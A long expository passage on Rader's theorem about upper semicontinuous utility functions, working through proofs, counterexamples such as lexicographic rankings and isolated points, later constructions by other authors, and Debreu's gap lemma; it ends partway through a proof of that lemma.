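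The same method works on a continuous scale. Let the options be quantities strictly between 0 and 1, with more being better, and let the base consist of the intervals with rational endpoints. Suppose the list begins with (1/4, 1/2), (1/3, 2/3) and (0, 1/3), which have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The remaining intervals have a total weight of 1/8. Since W(x) is the interval (0, x), a base interval counts towards v(x) when its right endpoint is at most x. Of the first three intervals, only the third counts towards v(0.4), the first and third count towards v(0.5), and all three count towards v(0.7). So v(0.4) is between 1/8 and 1/4, v(0.5) is between 5/8 and 3/4, and v(0.7) is between 7/8 and 1.

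This v jumps at every rational quantity. For example, v(0.5) exceeds v(t) by at least 1/2 for every t below 0.5, because the interval (1/4, 1/2) lies inside W(0.5) but not inside any smaller worse set. The jumps come from the choice of list and not from the preference, which the continuous function u(t) = t also represents.

The proof uses every hypothesis. Transitivity makes the worse sets nested, so v never falls as options improve. Because W(x) is open, some base set around y lies inside W(x). Because the base is countable, every base set can have a positive weight while the total stays finite. Completeness ensures that the order of the numbers determines the ranking.

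The proof uses nothing else about X, so X can lack a notion of distance and can consist of separate pieces. Voorneveld and Weibull note that economics textbooks usually discuss continuous preferences on connected subsets of Euclidean space, which are subsets that don't split into separate pieces. Rader's theorem also covers sets that do split, such as the set of bundles made up of a whole number of cars and any quantity of petrol. These bundles lie on separate parallel lines in the plane. Like any subset of the plane, this set has a countable base, which consists of its intersections with the open rectangles whose corners have rational coordinates.

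De Pascale and Pegon describe the same construction for preferences whose better sets are open. They add up the weights of the base sets inside B(x) and subtract the total from 1, since better options have smaller better sets. They treat this as the first step in the classical proof of Rader's theorem. The second step is harder because v may not be upper semicontinuous and must be modified. Mehta (1997), in *A remark on a utility representation theorem of Rader*, claims that Rader's proof of an upper semicontinuous utility contains an error, but the argument for v is complete.

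### Without open worse sets

The lexicographic ranking of the unit square shows why upper semicontinuity matters. The ranking is complete and transitive, and the square is second countable in its usual topology. But no utility function represents the ranking, because each of the uncountably many values of the first coordinate would need its own interval of utilities, disjoint from the others.

The worse sets are not open. For example, W(1/2, 1/2) contains the point (1/2, 0) but no disc around it. The point (1/2, 0) is worse than (1/2, 1/2) because the first coordinates tie and its second coordinate is lower. But every disc around (1/2, 0) contains points (1/2 + ε, 0) for small ε > 0, and these are better than (1/2, 1/2) because their first coordinate is higher.

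We can still calculate v for this ranking, but v no longer represents the ranking. If a < 1, an open set inside W(a, b) cannot contain any point whose first coordinate is a, since it would also contain better points to the right. So the base sets that count towards v(a, b) are those entirely to the left of a, whatever b is. This means v increases with the first coordinate but is constant on every vertical line except the right-hand edge, where it increases with b because there are no points further right.

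### Without a countable base

Choosing a topology with enough open sets makes every worse set open. The discrete topology, for example, makes the lexicographic ranking of the unit square continuous, but that topology has no countable base, and the ranking still has no utility function.

A less extreme example shows that separability cannot replace the countable base. The tenant's flats, [0, 1] × {0, 1}, form a separable space under the order topology of the tenant's lexicographic ranking, which puts quiet before a balcony. The ranking is continuous in this topology, but no utility function represents it, so by Rader's theorem the space cannot have a countable base.

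This can also be shown directly. For each level of quiet a, the set W(a, 1) is open and contains (a, 0), so any base must include a set Gₐ that contains (a, 0) and lies inside W(a, 1). The best flat in W(a, 1) is (a, 0), since nothing lies between it and (a, 1), so (a, 0) is also the best flat in Gₐ. Different levels of quiet therefore give different base sets, and the base is uncountable. The topology cannot come from a distance, because a separable space with a distance has a countable base. The example therefore does not contradict Dean's version of Rader's theorem, which is for separable metric spaces.

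The proof fails if we replace the base sets with a countable set of options, even for some preferences that have a utility function. Suppose someone's favourite real number is √2, their second favourite is √3, and they are indifferent among all the others. W(√2) contains every number except √2, and W(√3) contains every number except √2 and √3. Both sets are open and contain all the rationals, so adding up weights on the rationals in each set would give √2 and √3 the same total. The base sum distinguishes them, because the interval (1.7, 1.8) contains √3 and so fits inside W(√2) but not inside W(√3).

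Some spaces are not even separable. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) gives the example of the plane with the order topology of its lexicographic ranking. In this topology, the vertical lines form an uncountable collection of disjoint open sets. The ranking is again continuous and has no utility function.

The countable ordinals, with later ones better, fail in another way. In their order topology, each worse set has a countable base because only countably many ordinals come before any given one. But the whole space has no countable base, and the ranking has no utility function. So a countable base for each worse set does not guarantee a utility function.

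Having a distance between options does not guarantee a utility function if the space is not separable. Reversing the direction of a construction by De Pascale and Pegon gives an example. The options are real-valued functions on the real line whose squared values have a finite total, so each function is nonzero at only countably many points. The distance between two functions is the square root of the total of their squared differences. One function is better than another if it becomes permanently zero earlier. If two functions become permanently zero beyond the same point t, one that is also zero at t is better than one that is not.

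This ranking is upper semicontinuous. The functions at least as good as a given one that becomes zero beyond t are those that are zero everywhere beyond t, or from t onwards if the given function is also zero at t. The limit of any convergent sequence of such functions is zero at the same points, so the set is closed. Yet for each t, some functions that become permanently zero beyond t are also zero at t, and others are not. As with the tenant's flats, a utility function would need a separate interval for every t, so none exists.

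### Preferences outside the theorem that have a utility function

Rader's conditions are sufficient for a utility function but not necessary. Suppose someone prefers every rational number to every irrational one and is indifferent within each group. The function that equals 1 on the rationals and 0 on the irrationals represents this preference. But the worse set of a rational number is the set of all irrationals, which is not open in the usual topology because every interval around an irrational number contains rationals. So the preference is not upper semicontinuous, even though the real line has a countable base. The base sum v does not represent the preference either, because no interval contains only irrationals and v is therefore 0 everywhere.

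For the same reason, the set of rationals is not open, so reversing the ranking does not make it upper semicontinuous. The preference has no upper semicontinuous utility function, because only an upper semicontinuous preference can have one. So upper semicontinuity is necessary for the full conclusion of Rader's theorem, but not for the existence of a utility function.

A countable base is not necessary either. If every set of real numbers is open, the space has no countable base, but u(t) = t still represents the ranking by size. A countable base guarantees that every upper semicontinuous preference on the space has a utility function, but a particular preference can have one without a countable base.

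The existence part of the theorem becomes an exact criterion when the topology is the preference relation's own order topology. The relation has a utility function if and only if that topology has a countable base. Bosi and Sbaiz include this condition in a list of equivalent ones for upper semicontinuous preferences.

If the order topology has a countable base, then v is a utility function, because the preference is continuous in that topology. Conversely, suppose a utility function exists. By Jaffray's version of order separability, there is a countable set D such that whenever x ≻ y, some d and d′ in D satisfy x ≽ d ≻ d′ ≽ y. Then y lies in W(d), which is inside W(x), and x lies in B(d′), which is inside B(y). So the worse sets and better sets of members of D generate the order topology. These sets and their finite intersections, together with X, form a countable base.

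For the ranking of rationals above irrationals, the order topology has only four open sets: the empty set, the rationals, the irrationals and the whole line. Its base is therefore finite, and the theorem applies. The tenant's ranking has no utility function, so it cannot be upper semicontinuous in any second countable topology.

### Rader's lemma on transitivity

A ranking that has a utility function must be complete and transitive, because any two real numbers can be compared and comparisons between numbers are transitive. However, transitivity sometimes follows from a weaker assumption. Rader's paper includes a lemma of this kind, which he calls a "remarkable result, due, in essence to Eilenberg" (quoted in Khan and Uyanık, 2018, *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*).

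In 1941 Samuel Eilenberg showed that a complete and continuous relation on a connected space is transitive if no two different options tie. A space is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty open sets that do not overlap. Rader's lemma allows ties, as does a similar theorem that Hugo Sonnenschein published in 1965. Neuefeind and Trockel (1994), in *Continuous Linear Representability of Binary Relations*, describe the condition that both results use in place of transitivity: if x ≻ y and z ∼ x, then z ≻ y. In words, if one option is better than another, any option that ties with the better one is also better than the worse one.

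If the relation is complete, the worse option can also be replaced by one indifferent to it. Suppose x ≻ y and z ∼ y, but x ≻ z fails. Then z ≽ x by completeness. If z ∼ x, the condition gives z ≻ y, which contradicts z ∼ y. If z ≻ x, the condition gives y ≻ x, which contradicts x ≻ y.

Transitivity can be proved along the lines of Khan and Uyanık (2019), *On an Extension of a Theorem of Eilenberg*. Suppose x ≻ y, and divide the options into two groups. The first contains every z with x ≻ z or z ≻ y, and is open because it is the union of W(x) and B(y). Any z in the second satisfies z ≽ x and y ≽ z. Neither relation can be a tie, since z ∼ x would give z ≻ y and z ∼ y would give x ≻ z, and either would put z in the first group. So the second group contains every z with z ≻ x and y ≻ z, and is open because it is the intersection of B(x) and W(y).

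The first group contains y, so in a connected space the other group must be empty. Thus whenever x ≻ y, every option z satisfies x ≻ z or z ≻ y. Transitivity follows, because if a ≽ b and b ≽ c but a ≽ c fails, then c ≻ a, so either c ≻ b, which contradicts b ≽ c, or b ≻ a, which contradicts a ≽ b.

Rader assumed more than this proof needs. According to Khan and Uyanık, his lemma also requires that, for every x, the options at least as good as x form a connected set. It also relies on full continuity, since its proof uses both open better sets and open worse sets.

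Connectedness rules out cycles. Khan and Uyanık give an example in which the options fill three separate intervals, (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). Within each interval, larger numbers are better. Every option in (1, 2) beats every option in (0, 1), and every option in (2, 3) beats every option in (1, 2), but every option in (0, 1) beats every option in (2, 3). The relation is complete and continuous and has no ties between different options, but it forms a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Khan and Uyanık prove that transitivity still follows when the space has at most two separate pieces.

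## Why the utility function can be chosen upper semicontinuous

The base sum v(x), which adds the weights of the base sets inside W(x), is a utility function for every upper semicontinuous preference on a second countable space. This proves the first half of Rader's theorem, that a utility function exists. The second half requires an upper semicontinuous utility function, and v is not always upper semicontinuous.

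### Where the base sum jumps

Let the options be all the numbers from 0 to 1 and the number 5. The open sets are those of the real line, restricted to the options. So {5} is open, because 5 is the only option in (4, 6), and [0, 0.1) is open, because it consists of the options in (−0.1, 0.1). Suppose someone prefers larger numbers among those from 0 to 1 and is indifferent between 5 and 0.

Nothing is worse than 0 or 5, so W(0) and W(5) are empty. For any x in (0, 1], the set W(x) = [0, x) ∪ {5} is open. The preference is therefore upper semicontinuous. It is also continuous, and u(x) = x on [0, 1] with u(5) = 0 is a continuous utility function for it.

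Every base for this space includes {5}, because a union of base sets can equal {5} only if one of them is {5}. We list {5} first, giving it weight 1/2, and omit the empty set, which a base does not need. No base set on the list lies inside W(0) or W(5), so v(0) = v(5) = 0. But {5} lies inside W(x) for every other x, so v(x) is at least 1/2 there. The set of options with v below 1/2 is therefore {0, 5}. This set is not open, because every interval around 0 contains small positive numbers, so v is not upper semicontinuous.

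A smaller weight for {5} would shrink the jump but not remove it. With a weight of 1/1000, the options with v below 1/1000 are still exactly 0 and 5. The other base sets don't cause a jump at 0, because each of them eventually drops out of the sum as x approaches 0. For example, [0, 0.1) counts only once x reaches 0.1.

The base sum for quantities strictly between 0 and 1 also jumps at every rational quantity, but it is upper semicontinuous because v jumps up on reaching each rational number q. A small step down from q therefore lowers v abruptly, but a small step up does not raise it abruptly. In the example with the isolated point, v jumps up immediately after 0, which upper semicontinuity forbids.

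The base sum fails to be upper semicontinuous here because 0 and 5 are tied, and options better than both lie arbitrarily close to 0 but not to 5. In general, it fails exactly when the ranking has a tied pair z ∼ x such that some open set around z contains nothing better than z, while every open set around x contains something better than x.

The proof of one direction follows the example. Some base set Bₖ contains z and nothing better than z. Bₖ lies inside W(y) for every y better than x, but not W(x), because it contains z. Every option better than x therefore has a value of at least v(x) + 2⁻ᵏ, and there are such options arbitrarily close to x.

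For the other direction, suppose v jumps up at x, so that for some r > v(x) every open set around x contains an option with a value of at least r. If y is better than x, then W(y) is an open set around x, so v(y) is at least r too. Choose N with 2⁻ᴺ < r − v(x). The base sets after the first N have a total weight of 2⁻ᴺ, which is less than v(y) − v(x), so at least one of the first N base sets lies inside W(y) but not inside W(x). As y gets worse while staying better than x, W(y) shrinks, and the collection of these sets can only lose members. The collection is finite and never empty, so some base set Bₖ belongs to it for every y better than x. No option y in Bₖ is better than x, since y would then lie in W(y) and be worse than itself. But Bₖ is not inside W(x), so it contains some z tied with x, and z is the other half of the pair.

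So v is always upper semicontinuous if no two different options tie. With ties, v can fail to be upper semicontinuous even without an isolated point. Suppose someone wants a room as close as possible to 20 degrees but does not notice any difference between temperatures from 1 to 2 degrees off. Then 21 and 21.5 degrees tie, but 21.5 is surrounded by temperatures that tie with it, while 21 has better temperatures just below it. A base interval such as (21.2, 21.8) counts towards every temperature less than 1 degree off, but not towards 21 degrees. The base sum therefore jumps up just below 21 degrees, even though this preference is continuous.

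### Mehta's criticism and a later proof

In the abstract of his 1997 note, Mehta claims that there is an error in "the classical Rader proof" that an upper semicontinuous utility function exists. He does not identify the faulty step there or connect the error with the jump in v. In the note he also discusses problems in proving that a continuous utility function exists, and poses open questions in utility theory.

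The jump does affect a more recent proof. Bosi and Franzoi's *A simple characterization of the existence of upper semicontinuous order-preserving functions* (2023) extends Rader's theorem to incomplete rankings. They assign each option x an open set that contains W(x) but not x. If an option is in this set, so is everything no better than that option. Their function's value at x is the sum of the weights of the base sets inside the set assigned to x, and they treat the function's upper semicontinuity as immediate.

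For a complete ranking, the assigned set has to be W(x), because if it contained an option at least as good as x, it would also have to contain x. So in the example with the isolated point, their function is v, which is not upper semicontinuous. The example meets all their assumptions, so the step does not hold as written. Their function still ranks the options correctly, and for complete rankings the conclusion of their theorem is Rader's theorem, which has a different, short proof.

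### A proof from a countable set of options

Since v is a utility function, the preference is order separable. So for a suitable countable set D of options d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, the weighted sum

u(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n with x ≽ dₙ

is a utility function. It is also upper semicontinuous.

Each term of the sum equals 2⁻ⁿ when x ≽ dₙ and 0 when x is worse than dₙ. For any number r, the set of options where the term is below r is either empty, the set of all options, or W(dₙ). All three sets are open, so each term is upper semicontinuous. W(dₙ) is open exactly when the options at least as good as dₙ form a closed set.

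To check the whole sum, suppose u(x) < r, and choose N large enough that 2⁻ᴺ < r − u(x). Among d₁, …, d_N, take those better than x. The worse sets of these finitely many options are open and contain x, so their intersection G is an open set around x. (If there are no such options, let G be the whole space.) Every option y in G is worse than all of them, so any of the first N terms in the sum for y is also in the sum for x. The remaining terms add at most 2⁻ᴺ. So u(y) ≤ u(x) + 2⁻ᴺ < r for every y in G, and the options with utility below r therefore form an open set.

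This proves Rader's theorem in full. Whatever error Mehta found is in Rader's argument, and the theorem does not depend on that argument. Bosi and Sbaiz, who cite Mehta's note, state Rader's theorem without reservation.

The last step of the proof works because the same N makes the remaining terms small at every point. It would fail for sums that converge at different rates at different points. For example, the functions min(nx, 1) on [0, 1] are continuous and increase with n, so each is a sum of n continuous, nonnegative terms. Their limit is 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else, so it is not upper semicontinuous.

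In the example with the isolated point, D can be the set of rational numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose the list begins with 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/4, which have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64. Both 0 and 5 are at least as good as 0 and worse than every other member of D, so u(0) = u(5) = 1/2. If x is strictly between 0 and 1/4, the sum for x includes the weight of 0 but none of the next five weights. The remaining weights total 1/64, so u(x) is between 1/2 and 33/64. As x approaches 0, more of the remaining rationals drop out of the sum and u(x) approaches 1/2, so the jump is gone.

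This u still jumps up at every rational above 0. For example, u(1/2) exceeds u(t) by at least 1/8 for every t below 1/2. Upper semicontinuity allows these jumps because u takes the higher value at the rational itself.

The sums v and u differ in when a weight counts. In v, the weight of Bₖ counts towards x when x is strictly better than everything in Bₖ. The options that satisfy this need not form a closed set; for {5}, they form (0, 1]. In u, the weight of dₙ counts towards x when x is at least as good as dₙ. We can change v in the same way by letting the weight of Bₖ count towards x when Bₖ contains nothing better than x. The options that satisfy this new condition form an intersection of closed sets, one for each member of Bₖ, so the new sum is upper semicontinuous. In the example, the weight of {5} now also counts towards 0 and 5.

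However, the new base sum can give two options the same value even when one is better. Suppose the options are the numbers from −1 to 1, and someone is indifferent among the negative numbers and ranks the rest above them, with larger numbers better. Then 0 is better than −1/2. But every base set that contains 0 also contains positive numbers, which are better than 0, so it does not count towards 0. The new sum therefore gives 0 and −1/2 the same value. This can happen only when no option lies strictly between the two, because if x ≻ z ≻ y, some base set around z lies inside W(x) and counts towards x but not towards y. There are at most countably many such pairs, up to ties, so we can repair the sum by adding a weight for the better option of each pair.

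The proof from D uses the countable base only to show that D exists, so an upper semicontinuous preference on any topological space has an upper semicontinuous utility function whenever it has any utility function. Bosi and Sbaiz include this among their equivalent conditions. They put the result together from a textbook by Douglas Bridges and Mehta and a paper by Gerhard Herden.

### Measuring the set of worse options

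Voorneveld and Weibull construct an upper semicontinuous utility function from the idea that the better an option is, the larger its set of worse options. They define the utility of x as the size of this set, W(x), using a notion of size from measure theory. To measure an irregular region of the plane, one can cover it with rectangles and add up their areas. The region's outer measure is the greatest lower bound of these totals over all such coverings.

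Voorneveld and Weibull replace the rectangles with the worse sets W(d) of countably many options d. These options form a set D that satisfies Jaffray's condition, so whenever x ≻ y there are d and d′ in D with x ≽ d ≻ d′ ≽ y. They give the members of D positive weights that sum to 1. The size of W(d) is the total weight of all members of D that are no better than d, the size of the empty set is 0, and the size of X is 1. The outer measure of any other set A is the infimum of the total sizes of countable collections of these sets that cover A. The utility u(x) is the outer measure of W(x).

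The definition needs a correction if D contains a worst option d₀. W(d₀) is empty, so its size should be 0, but the formula makes it at least the weight of d₀. Setting the size to 0 but keeping the weight of d₀ in the other sums would bring back the jump. In the example with the isolated point, a weight of 1/2 on the option 0 would then give u(0) = 0 and u(x) ≥ 1/2 for every x above 0. Both problems are avoided if all worst options in D have weight 0 and the other weights add up to 1.

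With this correction, u represents the preference. If d and d′ are in D and d ≻ d′, then d has positive weight, so W(d) > W(d′). For any x ≻ y, Jaffray's condition gives d and d′ in D with x ≽ d ≻ d′ ≽ y, so u(x) ≥ u(d) > u(d′) ≥ u(y).

This argument assumes that no collection of smaller sets covers W(d) with a total size less than that of W(d). Because the sets are nested, such a collection would need infinitely many ever larger sets, none of which covers W(d) alone. From some point on, their sizes would all be at least some fixed positive number, so their total size would be infinite. For the same reason, a single set is always enough to cover W(x), as Voorneveld and Weibull remark at the end of their proof. The utility of x is therefore the infimum of the sizes of W(d) over all d in D with d ≽ x, or 1 if there is no such d.

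With the same D and the same weights, this outer measure and the weighted sum over D are the same function. If x ties with a member of D, both give the total weight of the members no better than x. If x ties with no member but some members are better than x, Jaffray's condition puts another member between x and each better member. As we move down through the better members, each one eventually drops out of the total, so the infimum is again the weight of the members no better than x. If no member is as good as x, both functions give 1. The short proof therefore shows that the weighted sum is upper semicontinuous.

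Voorneveld and Weibull prove this directly, by cases. In the main case, x ties with a member of D and no option ranks immediately above x. They choose a member d* of D that is better than x but close enough that the members of D above x and no better than d* have total weight less than r − u(x). Everything in W(d*) then has utility below r. Their proof uses only the fact that the worse sets of members of D are open.

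The size of W(d) includes the weight of d, even though d is not in W(d). Without that weight, the function would count dₙ only when x is strictly better than dₙ. It would still represent the ranking, but it would rise just after each dₙ, as v does after 0.

### Changing the values of a given utility function

The classical proof adjusts the values of v. According to De Pascale and Pegon, this second step "is not easy" and relies on Debreu's gap lemma, which says that any set of real numbers can be relabeled in the same order so that both ends of every gap belong to the set. In the example with the isolated point, v takes the value 0 and values arbitrarily close to 1/2 from above, but none in (0, 1/2], so the upper end of this gap is not a value of v. Subtracting 1/2 from every value above the gap closes it and makes v upper semicontinuous.

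We cannot always close all such gaps at once by moving every value down by the total length of the gaps below it, because this can make distinct values equal. Suppose we start with the values in [0, 1], remove the open middle third, then the open middle thirds of the two remaining intervals, and so on forever, and also remove the upper end of every removed interval. Infinitely many values remain, but the gaps have a total length of 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, so every remaining value would move to 0. A relabelling that keeps the values distinct has to stretch some parts of the scale while closing the gaps.

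Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, observes that proofs of continuity usually rest on a theorem of Debreu in real analysis, and seeks to avoid it. The weighted sum over D already avoids that theorem when only upper semicontinuity is needed. Mehta returned to the subject with Gianni Bosi in a 2002 *Journal of Mathematical Economics* article on the existence of semicontinuous and continuous utility functions, which Bosi and Zuanon list with the subtitle "a unified approach and an elementary proof".

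There is also a formula that turns any bounded utility function into an upper semicontinuous one. De Pascale and Pegon (2025), in *A Rockafellar theorem for cyclically quasi-monotone maps*, introduced it for lower semicontinuous preferences, and reversing the ranking gives the version needed here. For a bounded utility function u, let

û(x) = the supremum of lim sup u(xₙ) over all sequences xₙ that converge to some x′ ∼ x.

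The supremum is the least upper bound, and lim sup u(xₙ) is the largest number that the values u(xₙ) keep coming arbitrarily close to. So û raises the utility of x to the highest level that u approaches near x or near any option tied with x.

In the example with the isolated point, v(0) = 0, but v approaches 1/2 along sequences that decrease to 0, so the new value at 0 is 1/2. Since 5 ties with 0, its new value is also 1/2, even though v(5) = 0 and no other option is near 5. All other values stay the same and are above 1/2. The new function represents the ranking and is upper semicontinuous.

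The usual way to make a function upper semicontinuous uses only sequences that converge to x itself. Here it would raise the value of option 0 to 1/2 and leave the value of option 5 at 0, even though the two options are tied. De Pascale and Pegon introduced their formula because the usual method can change the ranking.

Tied options get the same value under û by definition, so û is a utility function if û(y) < û(x) whenever x ≻ y. Suppose x ≻ y. Any sequence that converges to an option tied with y eventually stays inside the open set W(x), where u is below u(x), so û(y) ≤ u(x). Also, û is never below u, because a constant sequence at x is allowed. If some z lies strictly between x and y, the same argument with z in place of x gives û(y) ≤ u(z) < u(x) ≤ û(x). If nothing lies between them, W(x) contains only options no better than y, so û(y) = u(y) < u(x) ≤ û(x).

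Suppose û were not upper semicontinuous. Then for some number r there would be an option x with û(x) < r and a sequence of options xₙ converging to x with û(xₙ) ≥ r. Every xₙ is better than x, so W(xₙ) is an open set around x and contains all members of the sequence from some point on. If x_m is one of these, then xₙ ≻ x_m, and the first inequality of the proof gives u(xₙ) ≥ û(x_m) ≥ r. So u(xₙ) is at least r for every n. Then û(x) is also at least r, which contradicts û(x) < r.

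De Pascale and Pegon describe this as a proof of Rader's theorem for separable metric spaces. But the argument above uses the distance only to find the sequence xₙ. A countable base is enough for that, because it gives a shrinking sequence of open sets around x from which to choose the xₙ. So the formula works on every second countable space.

They combine the formula with a more explicit starting function than v. It applies to preferences on d-dimensional space for which the options at least as good as x form a closed, convex set C(x) (a convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points). In the version for upper semicontinuous preferences, the utility of x is minus the sum of the dimension of C(x) and its size under a bell-shaped weighting. A better option has a smaller set C(x). If the smaller set has a lower dimension, the dimension falls by at least 1, which outweighs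 any change in size because the size is positive and at most 1. If the dimension stays the same, the set loses a small ball of positive size, so its size falls. Better options therefore get higher utilities.

For the person who wants a room at 20 degrees, C(x) is an interval centred on 20, and we can measure it with a normal distribution that has mean 20 and a standard deviation of 1 degree. At 21 degrees, C(x) runs from 18 to 22, because being 1 degree off is as good as being 2 degrees off. Its size is about 0.954, so the utility is about −1.954. As the temperature approaches 21 from below, C(x) approaches the interval from 19 to 21, whose size is about 0.683, so the utility approaches about −1.683. The formula for û raises the utility of every temperature from 1 to 2 degrees off to this limit and leaves the others unchanged.

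## Upper semicontinuity and full continuity compared

Rader's theorem assumes that the worse sets are open and gives an upper semicontinuous utility function. Older theorems by Samuel Eilenberg and Gérard Debreu give a continuous one, but they also require the better sets to be open. Economists often want to know only whether a best option exists, and upper semicontinuity is enough for that.

### Best options on compact sets

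A set is compact if every collection of open sets that covers it includes finitely many that together cover it. On the line and in the plane, the compact sets are those that are closed and bounded. For example, suppose rice costs 2 euros a kilo, milk costs 1 euro a litre, and a consumer has 20 euros. The affordable bundles (a, b) of rice and milk form a compact set, a triangle that includes its edges.

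An upper semicontinuous preference on a non-empty compact set has a best option, meaning one that is at least as good as every other. Voorneveld and Weibull prove this by contradiction. If there were no best option, every option would be worse than some y, so the sets W(y) of options worse than y would cover the whole set. These sets are open, so by compactness finitely many of them, W(y₁), …, W(yₖ), would also cover it. Let y be the best of y₁, …, yₖ. Worse sets are nested, so W(y) would contain the others and therefore every option, including y. Then y would be worse than itself, which is impossible.

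Border proves the same result with closed sets. For each x, the options at least as good as x form a closed set. Any finite collection of these sets has a common member, namely the best of the options x that define them. In a compact space, all the sets then share at least one member. The best options are exactly the members common to all the sets, so they form a closed set. If the consumer with 20 euros ranks bundles by the product ab, the only best bundle is 5 kilos of rice and 10 litres of milk.

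Neither proof uses a utility function or a countable base. For example, the lexicographic ranking of the unit square has no utility function, but it is continuous in its order topology, and the square is compact in that topology. Every non-empty subset that is closed in this topology therefore has a best member.

A person who ranks 1 above all other numbers in [0, 1] and is indifferent among the rest has a preference that is upper semicontinuous but not continuous. It is upper semicontinuous because the worse set of 1 is [0, 1), which is open in [0, 1], and every other number has an empty worse set. It is not continuous because the better set of 0 is {1}, which is not open. The preference has a best option, as the theorem implies, but no continuous utility function.

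Without upper semicontinuity, a best option may be missing. Suppose larger numbers in [0, 1] are better, except that 1 ties with 0. Every number below 1 is worse than some larger number below 1, and 1 is only as good as 0, so no option is best. W(1/2) contains 1 but not the numbers just below 1, so it is not open. This preference has a utility function, which equals t for t < 1 and 0 at 1. The preference is also lower semicontinuous, but that guarantees only a worst option.

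Without compactness, even a continuous preference may have no best option. For example, there is no best option if the options are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and larger is better. Upper semicontinuity is also not necessary for a best option to exist. Someone who ranks 1 below all other numbers in [0, 1] and is indifferent among the rest has a best option in every non-empty set, but the preference is not upper semicontinuous because W(0) = {1} is not open.

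### What open better sets add

One reason to want a continuous utility function, according to Minguzzi (2009), is that without continuity the numbers would not correctly represent how close the options are. An upper semicontinuous function can give very different values to two almost identical options.

Full continuity also makes exact compensation possible. Suppose a consumer has a continuous preference over bundles of two goods and always prefers more of both. Border constructs a utility function by matching each bundle x with an equally good bundle (λ, λ). By continuity, the values of λ for which (λ, λ) is at least as good as x form a closed set, and so do those for which x is at least as good as (λ, λ). Neither set is empty, and by completeness they cover all values from 0 upwards. Two non-empty closed sets cannot cover a half-line without overlapping, so the consumer is indifferent between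 x and some (λ, λ). Only one λ works, because the consumer prefers more of both goods, and this λ is the utility of x. For example, a consumer who ranks bundles (a, b) by the product ab is indifferent between (2, 8) and (4, 4), so the utility of (2, 8) is 4.

If the preference is only upper semicontinuous, there may be no bundle with equal quantities of both goods that the consumer finds exactly as good as a given bundle. Suppose a shop gives a present to anyone who buys at least 3 kilos of rice, and a consumer values a bundle of a kilos of rice and b kilos of another good at a + b, plus 1 for the present. This preference is upper semicontinuous, and more of both goods is still better. The bundle (2, 4.5) is worth 6.5. Bundles with equal quantities are worth less than 6 if the quantities are below 3 and at least 7 otherwise, so none is exactly as good as (2, 4.5).

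### Eilenberg's and Debreu's theorems

In 1941 Eilenberg proved that a continuous preference on a connected, separable space has a continuous utility function if no two different options tie. Debreu removed the restriction on ties and proved a second theorem for second countable spaces, which need not be connected.

| Theorem | Space of options | Preference | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilenberg | connected and separable | continuous, without ties | continuous |
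| Debreu, first version | connected and separable | continuous | continuous |
| Debreu, second version | second countable | continuous | continuous |
| Rader | second countable | upper semicontinuous | upper semicontinuous |

In a connected and separable space, it is easy to show that a continuous preference has a utility function. Suppose x ≻ y. Every option is worse than x or better than y, so the open sets W(x) and B(y) cover the space. Neither is empty, since y belongs to W(x) and x belongs to B(y). Because the space is connected, the two sets must overlap. The overlap is an open set of options strictly between x and y, so it contains a member of the countable dense set. That set therefore satisfies order separability, and the preference has a utility function.

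This argument uses an open better set, and Rader's theorem has no version for connected and separable spaces. For a counterexample, take the tenant's flats, whose lexicographic ranking has no utility function, and add an option p that is worse than all of them. Let the open sets be the empty set and every set that contains p. Every non-empty open set then contains p, so the space is separable and connected. The worse set of p is empty, and the worse set of every flat contains p, so all worse sets are open and the preference is upper semicontinuous. But a utility function for this preference would also represent the ranking of the flats, so none exists.

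### Debreu's gap lemma

A continuous preference can have a discontinuous utility function. For example, suppose each rational from 0 to 1 has a positive weight, the weights have a finite sum, and u(x) is the total weight of the rationals no greater than x. Then u ranks the numbers from 0 to 1 by size but jumps at every rational above 0. If such a rational d has weight w, u takes no value from u(d) − w up to but not including u(d).

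Debreu's gap lemma deals with these missing values. A gap in a set S of real numbers is an interval of more than one point that contains no member of S, has members of S on both sides, and cannot be made longer. The lemma is that for every set S of real numbers, there is a strictly increasing function g on S such that every gap in g(S) is open (Ouwehand 2010, *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma*). An open gap excludes both of its endpoints, so they belong to g(S).

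For example, let S consist of [0, 1) and [2, 3]. The gap [1, 2) is not open because it includes 1. Let g(s) = s on the first piece and g(s) = s − 1 on the second. Then g(S) is the interval [0, 2], which has no gap. If S also contained 1, the gap would be (1, 2), which is already open. Moving the second piece down by 1 would then give 1 and 2 the same value, so g would no longer rank 2 above 1.

Suppose someone ranks the numbers from 0 to 2 by size, and let u(t) = t for t < 1 and u(t) = t + 1 for t ≥ 1. Then u jumps at 1, and its values fill [0, 1) and [2, 3]. Applying g to these values gives t again, which is continuous.

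If a utility function u represents a continuous preference and every gap in its values is open, then u is continuous. To prove this, we must show that for every number r, the options with utility below r form an open set, and so do those with utility above r.

- If r is the utility of some option y, they form W(y).
- If r lies in a gap, the upper end of the gap is the utility of some option y, and they again form W(y).
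- If r is neither a value nor in a gap, but has values on both sides, there are values arbitrarily close to r from below. The options below r then form the union of the sets W(y) for all y with u(y) < r.
- If all values lie on one side of r, they are either all the options or none.

All of these sets are open. The same argument, applied to better sets, covers the options above r. The part about options below r requires only that worse sets be open, which is why the lemma also appears in the classical proof of Rader's theorem.

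For the weighted sum over the rationals, moving each value down by the total length of the gaps below it would give every option the same value, so the proof of the lemma needs a less direct construction.

### A proof of the lemma

Ouwehand's proof first assigns new numbers to a countable part of S and then extends them to the rest. Let Z be a countable subset of S that contains a member from every interval with rational endpoints that meets S, both ends of every jump, and the least member of S if there is one. A jump is a pair of members of S with no other member between them. Ouwehand's definition includes only the lower ends of jumps, which is not enough. If S consists of 0 and the interval [1, 2], and Z omits 1, the construction gives 0 and 1 the same value.

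We list the members of Z and number them as for any countable set. The first member gets 1/2, and each later member gets the midpoint between the numbers of its nearest neighbours above and below among those already listed. If there is no neighbour below, we use 0 in its place, and if there is none above, we use 1. The resulting function f is strictly increasing, and its values lie between 0 and 1.

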